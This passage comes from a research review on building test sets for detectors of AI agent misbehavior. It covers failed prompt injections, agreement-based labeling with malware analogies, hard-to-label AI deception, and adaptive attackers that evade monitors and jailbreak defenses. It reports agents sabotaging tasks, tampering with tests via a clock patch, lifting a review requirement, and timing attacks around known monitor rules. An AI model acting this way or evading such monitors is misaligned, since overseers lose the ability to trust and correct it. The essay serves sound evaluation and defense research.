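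The banking shortfall had a smaller effect. If the dataset had included the 464 missing full hijacks and the baseline had caught 88% of them, the baseline's overall recall would have been two or three percentage points higher.

Filtering by an LLM's review was also possible and would have had a much larger effect. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama review the finished runs, and it approved only 3.6% of full hijacks, 45.2% of partial ones and 1.4% of delayed ones, often rejecting attacks as unrealistic. They didn't use these verdicts to select runs, and they checked 1,200 runs by hand and found 99.6% correctly labeled. If they had kept only the attacks Llama approved, 84% of those would have been partial hijacks. The baseline's recall would have dropped to about 20%, assuming it caught the same share of each pattern as before.

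Partial and delayed hijacks are hard for some detectors but not others. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small neural network that reads a run's steps in order. On test runs with tasks absent from the training data, it caught 98.6% of partial hijacks and 93.2% of delayed ones, and flagged none of 218 failed attacks. The simple baseline, retrained on the same data, caught 11.1% of partial hijacks and 17.1% of delayed ones, and flagged 17% of the failed attacks.

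DriftNet's scores may partly reflect quirks of the dataset. Because of how the runs were generated, the fictional user and company in a run are enough to predict with 87% accuracy whether it contains a successful attack. Abbasi and colleagues also found that several other detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, which a later section discusses. However, some of DriftNet's few mistakes may also be due to the data rather than the detector. In nine of the twelve attacks it missed, the step labeled as the injection contained no readable instruction.

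### What a failed attempt should count as

A test set builder who keeps failed attacks has to label them, and the choice of label can change a detector's score as much as removing them does. Labeling them as bad lowers DriftNet's recall from 98.5% to 77%, because DriftNet correctly doesn't flag attacks that the agent resisted. Labeling them as harmless raises the phrase rule's false positive rate on AgentDojo from zero to 88%, because the rule flags nearly every injection, whether or not the agent followed it.

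How to label a failed attack depends partly on who made the attempt. An agent that tries to sabotage its work and fails has still misbehaved, and its next attempt may succeed, so a misbehavior detector should flag it. A prompt injection is an outsider's attempt. An agent that ignores it has behaved well, and interrupting the agent would disrupt the user's task over an attack that did no harm. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for training detectors of unsafe agent behavior, labels a run safe if the agent spots an injection and refuses it. AgentDrift also treats failed attacks as negatives by default, though users can count them as positives.

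A security team whose detector is meant to find attackers may reasonably want to keep failed injections in the test set and label them as positives. A failed injection still shows that someone is attacking and which web page or mailbox the attack came from, and it might succeed against another model.

An agent may adopt the attacker's goal but fail to achieve it because it lacks the right tool, as would have happened to the hijacked banking agents in Llama's drafts. A label based only on the outcome groups that agent with the ones that refused, even though it misbehaved. Both versions of AlignmentCheck flagged unsuccessful attacks on AgentDojo somewhat more often than benign runs, and some of those extra flags may have been correct because the agent had adopted the attacker's goal.

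Among agents that never pursue the attacker's goal, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes those that recognize an injection and decline it from those that pass over it because it is unrelated to their current task. Explicit refusals seem to be rare. In the INFUSE experiments, most attacks failed, but no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of attacked runs.

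AgentDrift's failed attacks look quite different because the instructions to Llama required the agent to explain its refusal. These explanations average 54 words. A detector could learn to clear any run that contains one. It would do well on AgentDrift's failed attacks but might raise false alarms when an agent silently ignores an injection. DriftNet reads the agent's reasoning, so its perfect record on failed attacks may depend partly on these explanations.

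Treating failed attempts as a separate class avoids forcing them under either label. *BASIS* (2026), a defense against prompt injection, does something similar with two probes. One estimates whether the input contains an injection. The other, trained only on attacks, both successful and failed, estimates whether the model will follow the injection. The defense blocks the input only if both scores are high. Using the first score alone would have blocked many attacks that the model could resist by itself.

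A separate class also lets readers calculate recall with or without failed attempts, as the AgentDojo and AgentDrift tables do. This requires builders to record whether the agent encountered the attack, whether it acted on it, and whether the attacker achieved their goal. If builders delete failed attempts while collecting cases, nobody can later calculate R<sub>f</sub> or tell whether the deletion raised or lowered the score.

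## Whether requiring agreed labels removes the hard cases

A complete record of what an agent did may not show whether it misbehaved, and judges who read the same record often disagree. Many test set builders drop the disputed runs because nobody can grade a detector against an uncertain answer. Critics worry that these are the runs a detector is most likely to miss.

Requiring agreed labels may remove hard cases because judges and detectors usually read the same evidence. If an agent writes that it is sabotaging its work, the judges will agree and the detector will probably flag the run. If the sabotage looks like a mistake, the judges may disagree, and the detector may give the run a low score for the same reason. The same concern applies to AutoMonitor-Bench's clear-pair rule.

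Suppose 1,000 runs contain sabotage. In 700 of them the evidence is plain, so judges agree on 95% and a detector catches 90%. In the other 300 the evidence is faint, so judges agree on 30% and the detector catches 40%. The detector's true recall is 75%. Requiring agreed labels keeps 665 plain cases and 90 faint ones. If agreement and detection are unrelated within each group, recall on those cases is 84%. The requirement probably also removes hard negatives, which raises measured recall further.

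Keeping every disputed case can instead make measured recall too low. If the judges wrongly add 100 harmless runs to the 1,000 real cases, and the detector flags only 5 of those 100, measured recall falls to 69%.

The worry is weaker when labels come from evidence the detector lacks. METR didn't need judges to agree on which agents in its experiment had a side task, because it had assigned the side tasks itself. The transcript of an agent with a side task could therefore be labeled correctly even if it looked entirely innocent.

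### An experiment with plagiarism detectors

Malware researchers met this problem early, because antivirus products often disagree about which family a malicious program belongs to. In *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2010) examined a leading method by Ulrich Bayer and colleagues, which ran malware in a sandbox (an isolated test system) and grouped samples that behaved alike. Bayer's team scanned 14,212 samples with six antivirus programs, then tested the method on the 2,658 (19%) for which a majority of the programs agreed on the family.

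The method had a precision of 0.984 and a recall of 0.930. To compute precision in clustering, researchers match each group the method produced to the family it overlaps most, then calculate the share of samples that fall inside those overlaps. For recall, they match each family to the group it overlaps most and calculate the same share. The F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.956.

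Li and colleagues suspected that the 2,658 samples were easy. They knew of no accepted way to test this directly, so they tried three plagiarism detectors, which look for copied software by comparing the requests that programs make while running. One compared whole sequences of requests, and two compared the sets of three consecutive requests that each program made. None was designed to cope with the tricks that malware authors use to disguise their code, so they would be expected to do poorly on hard samples. All three did about as well as the specialized method, and one did slightly better, which suggested that the samples were easy.

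They then tried to repeat the result with samples from VX Heavens, an online malware archive. They drew 5,121 at random, and 3,841 of these ran successfully in both required sandboxes. Four antivirus programs all named the same family for 1,114 of those. This filter was stricter than Bayer's because it required unanimity, so the samples should have been at least as easy. But every method they tried did badly, as the F-measures in the table show.

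| Method | Bayer's agreed samples | VX Heavens agreed samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer's malware clustering | 0.956 | 0.630 |
| Plagiarism detector, triples of API calls | 0.952 | 0.613 |
| Plagiarism detector, sequences of API calls | 0.943 | 0.609 |
| Plagiarism detector, triples of system calls | 0.960 | not tested |

(API calls and system calls are two kinds of request. The sandbox used for the plagiarism detectors on the VX Heavens samples didn't record system calls.)

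The change of sandbox probably wasn't the main cause. When Li and colleagues used the new sandbox on Bayer's samples, the two remaining plagiarism detectors still scored 0.933 and 0.946. Bayer's own method used the same sandbox for both collections.

The size of the families was a better explanation. Two families made up 48.5% and 27% of Bayer's samples, while the largest family in the VX Heavens set made up only 14%. Large families make a high score easier to get by luck. If seven of eight samples come from one family and one comes from another, any division into groups of seven and one has a precision and recall of at least 7/8, even if it isolates the wrong sample. If each family has four samples, 36 of the 70 ways to choose the first of two groups of four give the lowest possible score, 4/8.

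Li and colleagues randomly removed samples from the two big families in Bayer's collection until each had 200 left. The F-measure of Bayer's method fell from 0.956 to an average of 0.815 over ten runs. This drop is a little under half the size of the drop to 0.630, so family size seems to explain only part of the difference between the two collections. The agreement filter may have helped create the imbalance, if antivirus companies agree more readily on names for big, well-known families.

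Li and colleagues concluded that their work "arguably leaves our conjecture unresolved". The VX Heavens result shows that samples can be hard to cluster even when antivirus programs agree on them. It doesn't show whether disputed samples are harder, because both experiments used only agreed samples. A direct test would compare scores on the 2,658 samples that Bayer's filter kept with scores on the 11,554 it dropped, but the dropped samples had no trusted labels.

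### How later malware research treated agreement

Later papers stated the conjecture more confidently than Li and colleagues did. In *AVCLASS*, Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues (2016) describe Li and colleagues as arguing that a majority rule biases the evaluation toward samples that are easy to cluster. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021) presents the bias as a fact and says that such a rule leaves only "easy" samples, which existing tools already recognize.

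Sebastián and colleagues responded by dropping fewer samples. Their tool, AVClass, cleans up the names that antivirus products give a sample and picks the most common one, even if most products gave other names. It also reports how many products gave each name, so researchers can apply a stricter rule.

The case for bias is stronger when the vote is about whether a file is malicious. Researchers often discard files that only some products flag. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes these files as harmless programs that look malicious and malicious programs that are hard to detect. It warns that removing them "will artificially inflate the measured accuracy", and gives the original EMBER dataset as an example. Because each vote is a detection result, a malicious file that few products flag is by definition hard for those products,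 though a new detector that looks for different signs might find it easy. Agreement on a family name is a less direct measure of difficulty, since every product can detect a file but give it a different name.

The choice of rule can greatly change a dataset. Hurier, Allix and colleagues (2016), in *On the Lack of Consensus in Anti-Virus Decisions*, compared two common rules on about 2 million Android apps scanned by 66 antivirus products. Counting an app as malware if any product flagged it gave 689,209 malicious apps. The stricter rule, which required two of ten popular products to flag the app and removed anything labeled as adware, left 44,615, about 6% as many. Hurier and colleagues warn that researchers could make a detector look better by choosing a rule that excludes difficult cases. But the excluded 94% were not all hard-to-detect malware. Some were surely false alarms by a single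 product, and others were adware removed on purpose.

### Checking agreement against experts

Experts who take a malware sample apart can often identify its family even when antivirus products disagree. Researchers can therefore use expert labels to examine which samples an agreement filter keeps and drops.

MOTIF, the malware collection built from security companies' reports, has such labels. When Joyce and colleagues applied a majority vote to it, 1,198 samples had no majority, so the usual filter would have dropped 39% of the collection. Even on the remaining samples, the majority label was correct only 62% of the time.

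Wrong labels can also inflate a tool's score if the tool makes the same mistakes as the people or programs that produced the labels. AVClass had F-measures of 0.918 and 0.942 on two older collections that researchers had labeled by majority vote, but only 0.716 on MOTIF. Joyce and colleagues think the older scores were probably too high because AVClass also works by counting votes. The same could happen with AI detectors if one language model labels the runs and a closely related model is then tested as a detector.

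*AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors on 8,172 Android malware samples labeled from expert reports. Two labeling tools, AVClass2 and ClarAVy, both named a family for 7,243 of the samples, and they named the same wrong family for 1,838 of these (25%). When the tools agreed, they were wrong almost a third of the time. Some of these errors may be disputes about where one family ends and another begins, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the expert reports can be wrong too.

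The two tools were also far from independent, since both start from the same antivirus results. Antivirus products also share technology. In *MalDICT*, Joyce, Raff and colleagues (2023) found 11 products that used the BitDefender engine to some degree. The researchers count related products as one vote and by default require five votes to accept a label for a file's behavior or platform. For rarer labels, such as the security flaw a file exploits, they accept a single vote, because a stricter rule would lose too many correct labels.

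Evasive malware may get too few detections to pass any strict labeling rule. In AndroTruth, at least 42 products flagged every sample of the Cookiethief family, while some samples of the Gigabud family had no detections. A filter requiring even a few detections would remove those Gigabud samples from the test.

AndroTruth also provides the most direct test of whether confident labels select easy samples, and the effect appears small. ClarAVy gives each sample a family name and a confidence score. Bai and colleagues kept only samples above a score cutoff and trained classifiers on them twice, once with expert labels and once with ClarAVy's labels, grading both versions against the expert labels. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, AndMFC, as the cutoff rose.

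| Minimum confidence | Samples kept | Trained on expert labels | Trained on ClarAVy's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4,421 | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| 0.5 | 3,482 | 97.8% | 81.3% |
| 0.6 | 2,662 | 97.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.7 | 1,747 | 98.4% | 89.2% |

Accuracy rose by 15 percentage points with ClarAVy's labels, but by less than one point on the same samples with expert labels. Most of the 15 points therefore came from better training labels. A researcher without expert labels might have concluded instead that the filter was selecting much easier samples.

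This is good evidence against a large effect, though only for one task. Even the loosest filter had already removed nearly half of AndroTruth. The error rate of the classifier trained on expert labels halved, from 3.3% with no confidence filter to 1.6% with the strictest one. This comparison is rough because the mix of families changed too. Telling known families apart is also a different problem from noticing that a file is malicious, so the result is weak evidence about samples like the undetected Gigabud files.

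### Deception may have few agreed cases

A malware analyst can settle many disputes by studying the program. It can be harder to settle whether an AI system is deceiving someone, because the answer depends on what the system believes and is trying to do.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, three Google DeepMind researchers argue that the field lacks confidently labeled examples of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. They give three reasons why a case that looks like strategic deception may be something else.

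Misleading behavior may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may mislead its owner into thinking it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

The model may also be role-playing. One prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also wrote stage directions, such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

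Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always stopped playing the characters in MASK when told it could stop role-playing. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore have been an honest mistake, not a lie.

Some cases remain unclear even when a model's output includes a reason for its answer. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by a statement that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The answer was deliberately false, but the statement suggests that it was not meant to fool the user, so judges could reasonably disagree about whether to call it deception.

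One solution is to count a case as deceptive only if the model states its intention in its written reasoning. The DeepMind researchers consider this sound for current models but incomplete, because it labels all unstated deception as harmless. This is worse than dropping the hard cases, because a detector that caught unstated deception would seem to raise false alarms, while one that only searched the reasoning for admissions would look excellent.

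The researchers also consider having builders look for statements the model knows to be false, whatever its motive, but builders would still have to establish what the model believes. Builders could instead train a model to hold a particular belief, but they would need to check that the training had worked. Cases from real use involve actions, which can reveal more about a model's beliefs than conversation does, but these cases often have several plausible explanations.

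These problems are most serious for detectors of strategic deception. By contrast, the clock patch from the first section counts as tampering whatever the agent believed. The DeepMind paper argues that nobody can currently check whether a detector tested on simpler lies will work on strategic ones, but it doesn't claim that such a detector will fail.

### Borderline lies in a 2026 dataset

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report how many labels changed when they checked for borderline cases. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of open models, using 12 kinds of situation that encourage lying. They first asked a question neutrally to learn what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure, for example by having the model speak for a company with something to hide.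 They counted conflicting answers as a candidate lie.

GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates to remove borderline cases, with access to the correct answers and other background information. About 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, the researchers' term for a model judging a message differently when it is presented as the model's own, 46% changed.

Many of these changes probably corrected mistakes. In the sycophancy tests, the original rule labeled an answer a lie whenever a hint about the user's opinion moved the model's answer toward that opinion. But adding a hint sometimes changed answers at random, in either direction, so the rule also labeled random changes toward the user's opinion as lies. Those labels would have made a good detector look worse than it was.

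Other changes may have removed real but subtle lies. Hopkins and colleagues compared how often models lied under the two labeling methods. That comparison can't show whether the check raised or lowered detectors' scores, or by how much.

Hopkins and colleagues compared their labels with human judgment on only a small sample. One of the researchers labeled ten examples in most categories, and GPT-5 agreed with her on all ten for sycophancy, eight for factual lies and seven for false explanations of the model's own reasoning. In this last category, the majority verdict of five language models also matched hers in only seven of ten cases, even though Claude Opus 4 always agreed with the majority. As with the antivirus tools, agreement among similar judges was weak evidence that they were right. The researchers say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

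Noisy labels may also have affected what their detectors learned. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but only to 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. The researchers suggest that a detector trained on sycophancy may simply recognize when a model agrees with someone. A high score on familiar, consistently labeled cases would not reveal this.

### Why fooling a detector can make the label unclear

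Some researchers argue that labels of intent are least reliable when someone is trying to fool the detector. The problem is smaller for a detector that looks for a concrete event, such as an agent copying a secret file to an outside server. Testers can search for ways to copy the file without raising an alarm, and each one they find is clearly a miss by the detector because the file reached the server.

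Suppose the detector instead looks for intentional misbehavior, and an agent setting up online storage leaves a folder open to the public. It writes in its reasoning that the open folder will let it steal the files later. Nearly every judge would call this intentional, and a good detector would flag it. A tester who wants to fool the detector would start by deleting that sentence. The detector's score may then fall below the threshold, but the judges will no longer agree, because people often leave folders open by accident.

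An agreement filter would remove this attack from the test set, along with most others that succeed in the same way. The detector could then keep a high score however hard the testers tried, because the attacks that beat it would also lack agreed labels and be dropped. In the first section's formula, the testers would lower *d* and *w* together.

Testers have seen the original reasoning, which the judges have not, so they could keep the original label, as METR did when it edited the confessions in its prompted sabotage. But it is less clear whose intent that label describes, because a person chose the attack, a cooperative model carried it out on request, and someone then edited the transcript. If the label describes the action, it is still correct, since the folder is still open. If it describes the agent's intent, the testers may have created a transcript that no scheming agent would produce.

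### What to do with disputed cases

Defenders of agreement filters reply that evaluators cannot use a disputed label to score a detector. Without knowing whether a run was sabotage, they cannot tell whether a detector that did not flag it missed something. Including such runs would mix the detector's errors with the judges' and could reward a detector for sharing the judges' biases.

This is a good reason not to treat disputed cases as ordinary positives, but builders don't have to delete them. Suppose a detector flags 180 of 200 agreed bad cases and 40 of 100 disputed ones. Its recall on the agreed cases is 90%. If the 40 flagged disputed cases are bad and the other 60 are harmless, its recall on all bad cases is 220/240, or 92%. If the 40 are harmless and the 60 are bad, recall is 180/260, or 69%. Reporting the disputed cases separately lets readers see that recall on all bad cases could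 be as much as 21 points below the reported 90%, but at most 2 points above it.

A wide range can make it hard to choose between two detectors, but better evidence can narrow it. Ideally, the judges should see more than the detector does, such as the agent's full instructions, the final state of its files, or what happened later. Waiting can also help. Joyce and colleagues could include the challenge files in EMBER2024 only because they waited at least a month for antivirus products to agree.

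Expert review can resolve many disputes, but it is slow. Joyce and colleagues' MOTIF paper cites an estimate that fully analyzing one unfamiliar malware sample takes ten hours on average. Bai and colleagues discarded only 4 of the 8,421 samples they had identified for AndroTruth because expert reports conflicted. But the experts had chosen which malware to write about, so this low rate may not hold for a random sample of disputed files. Builders of AI test sets could save money by sending experts a random sample of the disputed runs instead of all of them.

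Experiments on the model may help more with questions of intent than additional judges would. Researchers can rerun an agent with small changes to its situation, such as what a folder contains. If the agent leaves the folder open only when it contains something worth stealing, it is much less likely to have done so by accident. This method takes many runs and access to the same model, and a model that recognizes the experiment may behave differently.

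Builders can also label actions instead of intentions. Judges who can't agree on whether an agent meant to expose a folder can still agree that it did. Labeling actions keeps subtle sabotage in the test set as long as the damage is visible, but it also counts honest mistakes as bad cases. That works for a detector meant to prevent damage, since an exposed folder needs closing either way, but not for one meant to show a company whether its model is scheming. For that purpose, builders should report a high score on agreed cases as recall on recognizable scheming only.

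## Whether a test set should include attackers who adapt

When a filter starts blocking a spammer's messages, the spammer can rewrite them. Rewriting takes effort, so how hard the next batch is to catch depends partly on how much the spammer stands to earn. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this as a game between a filter and an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the detector.

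### Spam filtering as a game

The filter in the game gives each word a score, which is the logarithm of how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. To get a blocked message *x* through, the attacker has to make changes that bring the total below the threshold, and each change has a cost. Let *x′* be the cheapest version that passes, W(x, x′) the total cost of the changes, and G the gain from getting the message through. The attacker then sends

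**x′ if W(x, x′) < G, and x otherwise**

An attacker can disguise a message barely over the filter's threshold with little effort. Disguising a message far above the threshold may take more effort than the message is worth, so the attacker sends it unchanged and the filter catches it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a plain spam filter on the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam, and it missed 94. They then let an attacker add words at a cost of 1 each, with a gain of 20 for every message that got through, so the attacker could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The same filter now missed all 481, which took its recall from 80% to zero. Its false alarms stayed at 2, because the attacker can't change other people's mail. When the attacker could only replace words with synonyms, at the same cost, the filter missed 408.

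They also built a filter that accounts for an attacker by checking whether a message could be a disguised version of some spam message. It missed only 93 of the messages with added words and 164 of those with synonyms. But the attacker had prepared these messages for the plain filter, so these counts measure the new filter's performance only on fixed attacks.

In a longer version of the game, the two sides took turns adapting. The attacker-aware filter did better than the plain one in every round, but its results kept alternating between two values instead of settling. Words that made spam look innocent in one round became so common in spam that they stopped working in the next. The attacker then dropped them, which made them useful again.

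In the game, each side knows a lot, including the other's costs. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* calls it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter, and studies how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it.

### Difficulty as a price

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, used a similar model to compute the least effort needed to get each phishing website that a detector caught past it. A change the site's operator could make within a day counts as one unit of effort, and one that takes weeks counts as four.

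Let R be a detector's recall on the unchanged sites, and S(B) the share of the caught sites that cost more than B to disguise. Against an attacker who will spend up to B on each site,

**recall = R × S(B)**

The four detectors did very well on unchanged sites, with AUROCs between 0.979 and 0.995. But the median cost of evasion was 2 units, and it was the same for the most and the least accurate detector. About 31% of the sites they caught could evade detection at a cost of one unit. A detector that catches 95% of unchanged sites would therefore catch about 66% (0.95 × 0.69) against an attacker who uses one unit per site.

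These estimates of attack effort are rough because Allagan and colleagues changed entries in a table of website features instead of modifying working websites, and their search always found the route that took the least effort. A real attacker working by trial and error might need more.

The formula from the first section assumes a fixed target population, in which the detector flags each attack with some probability *d*. With adaptive attackers, *d* also depends on the attacker's budget, and installing a new detector changes the population. A label such as "hard case" therefore has to specify a budget as well as a detector.

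Detectors can also change how many attacks occur. In a simulation in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a language model that could choose when to attack was active on 99% of its tasks without a monitor. When it knew a monitor's rule, it was active on 58% or 68%, depending on the monitor. Recall does not count the attacks that a detector deters.

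### Why fixed attacks are a weak test

Security researchers often say that testing a detector only on fixed attacks doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who adapts. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain why random sampling doesn't solve this problem. A few hundred or a few thousand random cases are often enough to estimate average performance. But if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker looking for one may find it quickly.

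In the notation used here, average recall is E[d(x)]. Worst-case recall is

**E[min d(x′)]**

where the minimum runs over every version *x′* of the attack that the attacker can afford and that still does the harm. Nobody can usually compute this minimum, so researchers search for it. If their search misses the best attack, the recall they report is too high. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, and they consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

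A defense can do much worse against attackers who adapt to it than against a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse). Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but under adaptive attack the rate exceeded 90% for most of them. Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors, and the rate was above 90% for three of those and 71% for the fourth.

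Tests from late 2026 gave similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against each of two kinds of web agent, across 10 and 11 defense setups. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the miss rate of one monitor for agent misbehavior ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how far the test attacks had been optimized.

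The gap can also be small when the attacker has few options. Pramod and colleagues gave an attacker up to five tries at disguising each of 80 harmful transcripts that their detector had caught. It succeeded on 5 of 40 prompt injections and 2 of 40 decomposition attacks. They warn that these results don't estimate how often a live attacker would escape detection, because theirs could only edit stored transcripts and couldn't make the agent act differently.

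### How much of the gap is adaptation

An attack success rate can be much higher than the detector's miss rate, because researchers usually count a goal as reached if any of the attacker's attempts works. If a detector catches 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries gets at least one past it 65% of the time.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measures how much repeated attempts matter by testing two small open models on 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with an attacker who had up to ten attempts. Two of the defenses tested, self-reminder and spotlighting, add instructions to the prompt. The layered defense combines both and also has the model check its own answer. The table shows the percentage of requests on which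 the attack succeeded.

| Defense | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Llama, self-reminder did no better than spotlighting against the fixed prompts, but the attacker with ten attempts beat spotlighting almost twice as often as it beat self-reminder.

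Bayoumi and colleagues then repeated the Qwen test on 100 requests with an attacker who never saw the model's replies and learned only that each attempt had failed. This attacker beat the layered defense on 41 requests, compared with 48 for an attacker who could read the replies and 11 for the fixed prompts. Most of the improvement over the fixed prompts therefore came from trying again, not from learning about the defense.

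Some requests were also much harder than others. The attacker beat the layered defense on Qwen 45% of the time within ten attempts. With an independent 9.7% chance of success on each attempt, it would have done so 64% of the time.

Unfamiliar attacks can also widen the gap. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests for one model and 94% for another, and that the detector flagged none of the successful attacks. But the attack had adapted to the model, not to the detector. The detector failed because the attacks were unlike the ones it could recognize, and a larger fixed test set might have revealed this weakness.

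An attacker who adapts without good information may do no better than a fixed attack. In *False Floors* (2026), an attacker who had to choose one approach for a whole group of models succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.3% for a fixed attack. An attacker who knew which model it faced did better. A score against an "adaptive" attacker is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say what the attacker knew.

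### Whether real attackers adapt

An attacker with unlimited time and full knowledge of the detector may not resemble anyone who will attack it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no evidence in a public database of AI incidents that anyone had used the mathematical attacks common in research. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had classified with low confidence. Most were unlike the detector's training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

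This is good evidence that simple tactics are common, but it can't show that sophisticated ones are rare. The sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so a page disguised well enough to look clearly harmless would have been left out. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

Attacks on AI agents look simple so far. Google reported in 2026 that the prompt injections it found in an archive of the public web were mostly experiments or pranks and didn't use the advanced methods described in recent research. It also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

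Researchers disagree about whether a defense deserves credit for making attacks take more resources. Apruzzese and colleagues think it does, because real attackers choose the method that takes the fewest resources and give up if it takes too many. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) disagrees, arguing that a defense is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise leave computing power unrestricted, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computing power it takes to break. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

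I think the answer depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

If each search took ten seconds instead of one, a spammer who needs a separate search for each of a million messages would need 104 more days of computing time. Someone who needs only one attack to work, such as an intruder after a company's secrets, would not notice the difference.

The gap also appears when the attacker has limited resources. Bayoumi and colleagues used a small open model as the attacker and gave it ten attempts. Attacking one request took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card.

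Evidence about human criminals may not apply to AI systems that misbehave on their own. Unlike a spammer, an agent doesn't pay for its attempts, but it may get only one, because its developer may investigate it or shut it down after a flagged attempt. If a detector catches 90% of attempts and the first alarm ends the attack, an agent's first attempt gets through 10% of the time. An attacker who can make ten attempts despite being caught gets at least one through 65% of the time.

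### Frozen attacks and misbehavior in the open

Builders can add successful adaptive attacks to a test set, but those attacks were adapted to an old target. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that beat a defended Qwen and tried each one once on Llama behind the same defense, where only 7% worked. Part of that drop may reflect Llama's greater resistance. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that successful attacks on one web agent could also work on others without further changes, so saved attacks don't always stop working when the target changes.

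A frozen set of attacks is unfair to the detector that those attacks beat, as is any set selected from one detector's misses. It may also be too easy for a later detector that nobody has tried to evade. It is still useful for checking whether old weaknesses have come back, which happened every second round in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game. But a score on saved attacks gives little evidence of what a new attacker could do, and researchers can learn that only by running a new search against the new detector.

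Some misbehaving agents may not try to hide what they did. An agent that games a test, for example, may only be trying to get a high score. The clock patch from the first section even had a comment describing the tampering. If most reward hacking is like this, an ordinary sample of recent cases is a better guide to recall than a set of attacks designed to evade the detector.

This could change if developers trained agents to avoid the detector's alarms. Training would then favor the hacks that the detector misses, whether or not the agent intended to hide anything. Some agents already act in ways that conceal what they did, like the one that briefly lifted a review requirement.

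### Which claims need an adaptive attacker

A developer who wants to know what share of last month's reward hacking a detector caught doesn't need adaptive attackers in the test set. Those cases have already happened, so a random sample with good labels can estimate that share. Adding adaptive attacks would make the estimate worse unless they appeared as often as they do in real use.

A claim that a detector will stop a determined attacker concerns the worst case, so the test set needs to include attackers who adapt to the detector. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) likewise states that the setting in which the attacker knows the defense "governs any robustness claim". Even a thorough search for attacks can't prove such a claim, because failing to find a way past the detector doesn't show that none exists.

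The two figures can differ widely for the same detector. If it catches 90% of ordinary attacks but 10% of adaptive ones, and 2% of attacks are adaptive, its average recall is 88%. The adaptive attacks barely lower that average, but like the hard attacks discussed earlier, they may do much of the damage.

Last month's recall predicts next month's well only if attackers don't respond to the detector in the meantime, and a fixed sample contains no information about whether they will.

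### What a report should state

Researchers who test only fixed attacks can say so and limit their claims. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, specifies that its attacker draws from a fixed set of strategies and gets no feedback from the detector. Researchers who report an adaptive score should describe four things about the attacker:

- **Knowledge.** Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker knew only what the replies revealed, while Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' attacker knew how each defense worked but could not see its weights.
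- **Number of queries.** This should include failed attempts, and whether an alarm has any consequences for the attacker.
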